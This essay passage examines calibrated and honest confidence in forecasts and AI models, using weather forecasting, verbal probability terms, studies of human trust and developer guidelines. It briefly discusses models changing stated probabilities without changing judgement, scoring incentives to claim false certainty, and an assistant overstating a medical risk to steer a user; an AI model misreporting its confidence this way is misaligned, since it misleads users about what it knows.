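
One way to tell whether training has changed a model's judgement or only the probabilities it states is to check its decisions, which a change in judgement should also affect. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a small model for better hail probabilities, its separate decisions about warnings barely improved. That looks like a change in reporting rather than in judgement.

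Another test is coherence. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidence in its different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling several answers to the same question. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks, where the model could still be very confident in contradictory answers. At least on those tasks, the model's stated probabilities can't all reflect one coherent opinion.

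### Overstating a risk on purpose

Meteorologists say a forecaster hedges whenever the forecast differs from the forecaster's judgement, in either direction. This is Murphy and Epstein's definition, which Wilson and Ebert quote in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*. In everyday English, hedging means saying "60%" instead of a flat "yes", but under this definition the flat "yes" is usually the hedge, because hardly anyone is certain about the weather. A chatbot also hedges in this sense when it is 60% sure and gives a bare answer.

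Some scores reward overstatement. A forecaster judged only on the share of events they warned of does best by always warning. Under Peirce's score, a forecaster does best by warning whenever the probability is above roughly the base rate, which for Finley's tornadoes means any probability above 1.9%.

Television audiences seem to apply a score of this kind, since they blame a forecaster for rain that ruins a picnic but are pleased by unexpected sunshine. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver (2012) reports that when the Weather Channel stated a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Local stations in Kansas City did worse. When they forecast rain with certainty, it stayed dry about a third of the time.

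This practice has some merit. A viewer who ignores any chance of rain below 20% may be better off with an inflated number. Regular viewers may also learn that "20%" means "probably dry", and then they lose no information, because the forecasts still separate wet days from dry ones equally well.

But the forecaster is making other people's decisions for them, as with inflated fog forecasts for an airport. The forecasts mislead newcomers most, and anyone who learns to discount them may also discount a 20% that someone else means literally. The forecaster could instead say "5%, but take an umbrella if getting wet would spoil your day", which gives the same protection without a false number. A language model has more room for that sentence than a weather graphic does, so an assistant has less excuse for saying a symptom is "quite likely" to be serious just to get someone to a doctor.

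### What the listener understands

A stated probability can match the speaker's judgement and still leave the listener with a false belief, and this is more likely when it is stated in words than as a number. In 1951, a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, later asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

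Defining terms such as "likely" does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from its reports and found that readers took such terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most readers may therefore misunderstand a model that honestly says "very likely" when it means 95%.

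People also take cues from things other than statements of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read models' default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person expressions of doubt made people less inclined to agree with a system's answers and more accurate overall.

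*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a November 2026 experiment in which 300 novices learned to judge blood cells. They all practised with the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time, but each of three groups saw its output in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted category.

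When the novices later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

The novices began far too sure of themselves, with almost half their judgements at or below 10% or at or above 90%. The cautious display probably helped because it showed them more moderate numbers, whereas the accurate one confirmed their habit of giving extreme ones. The paper cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people who made decisions with an AI's help shifted their own confidence towards the AI's average confidence, which worsened calibration for the majority who were overconfident to begin with. A cautious display would presumably harm learners who were too timid.

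This gives limited support for showing people a number that doesn't match the AI's accuracy. The experiment measured what people had learned once the AI was gone. Someone deciding about a patient with the AI's help needs to know how likely the AI is to be right, and the cautious numbers are misleading about that. The classifier's 70% could also have been presented truthfully as an estimate of how sure skilled people would be, because the classifier had learned from the pooled and recalibrated judgements of skilled human annotators. The experiment involved an image classifier and inexperienced learners, so the result may not carry over to percentages in a chatbot's text.

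### What developers ask of their models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, said that models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

That ranking is sensible, but it doesn't by itself make honesty the best strategy for a model. The absolute error between confidence and outcome ranks answers in the same order if "no answer" counts as 50%, yet a model that is 70% sure would score best by claiming certainty. Whether a model has a reason to state 70% depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one ranked above it. The condition about affecting the user's behaviour concerns value, since it asks the model to mention doubt when it would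 affect a decision.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should both have calibrated uncertainty, based on evidence and reasoning, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it actually has. It also rules out white lies, so Claude should not exaggerate a risk, even for the user's own good.

A developer can check whether a model meets the request for calibration by comparing its stated probabilities with outcomes. To check that the model conveys only as much confidence as it has, the developer would need to measure that confidence separately from what the model states. If the prompt format changes the answer as much as it did in the Qwen2.5 audit, the developer would first have to decide which of the model's answers counts as its confidence.
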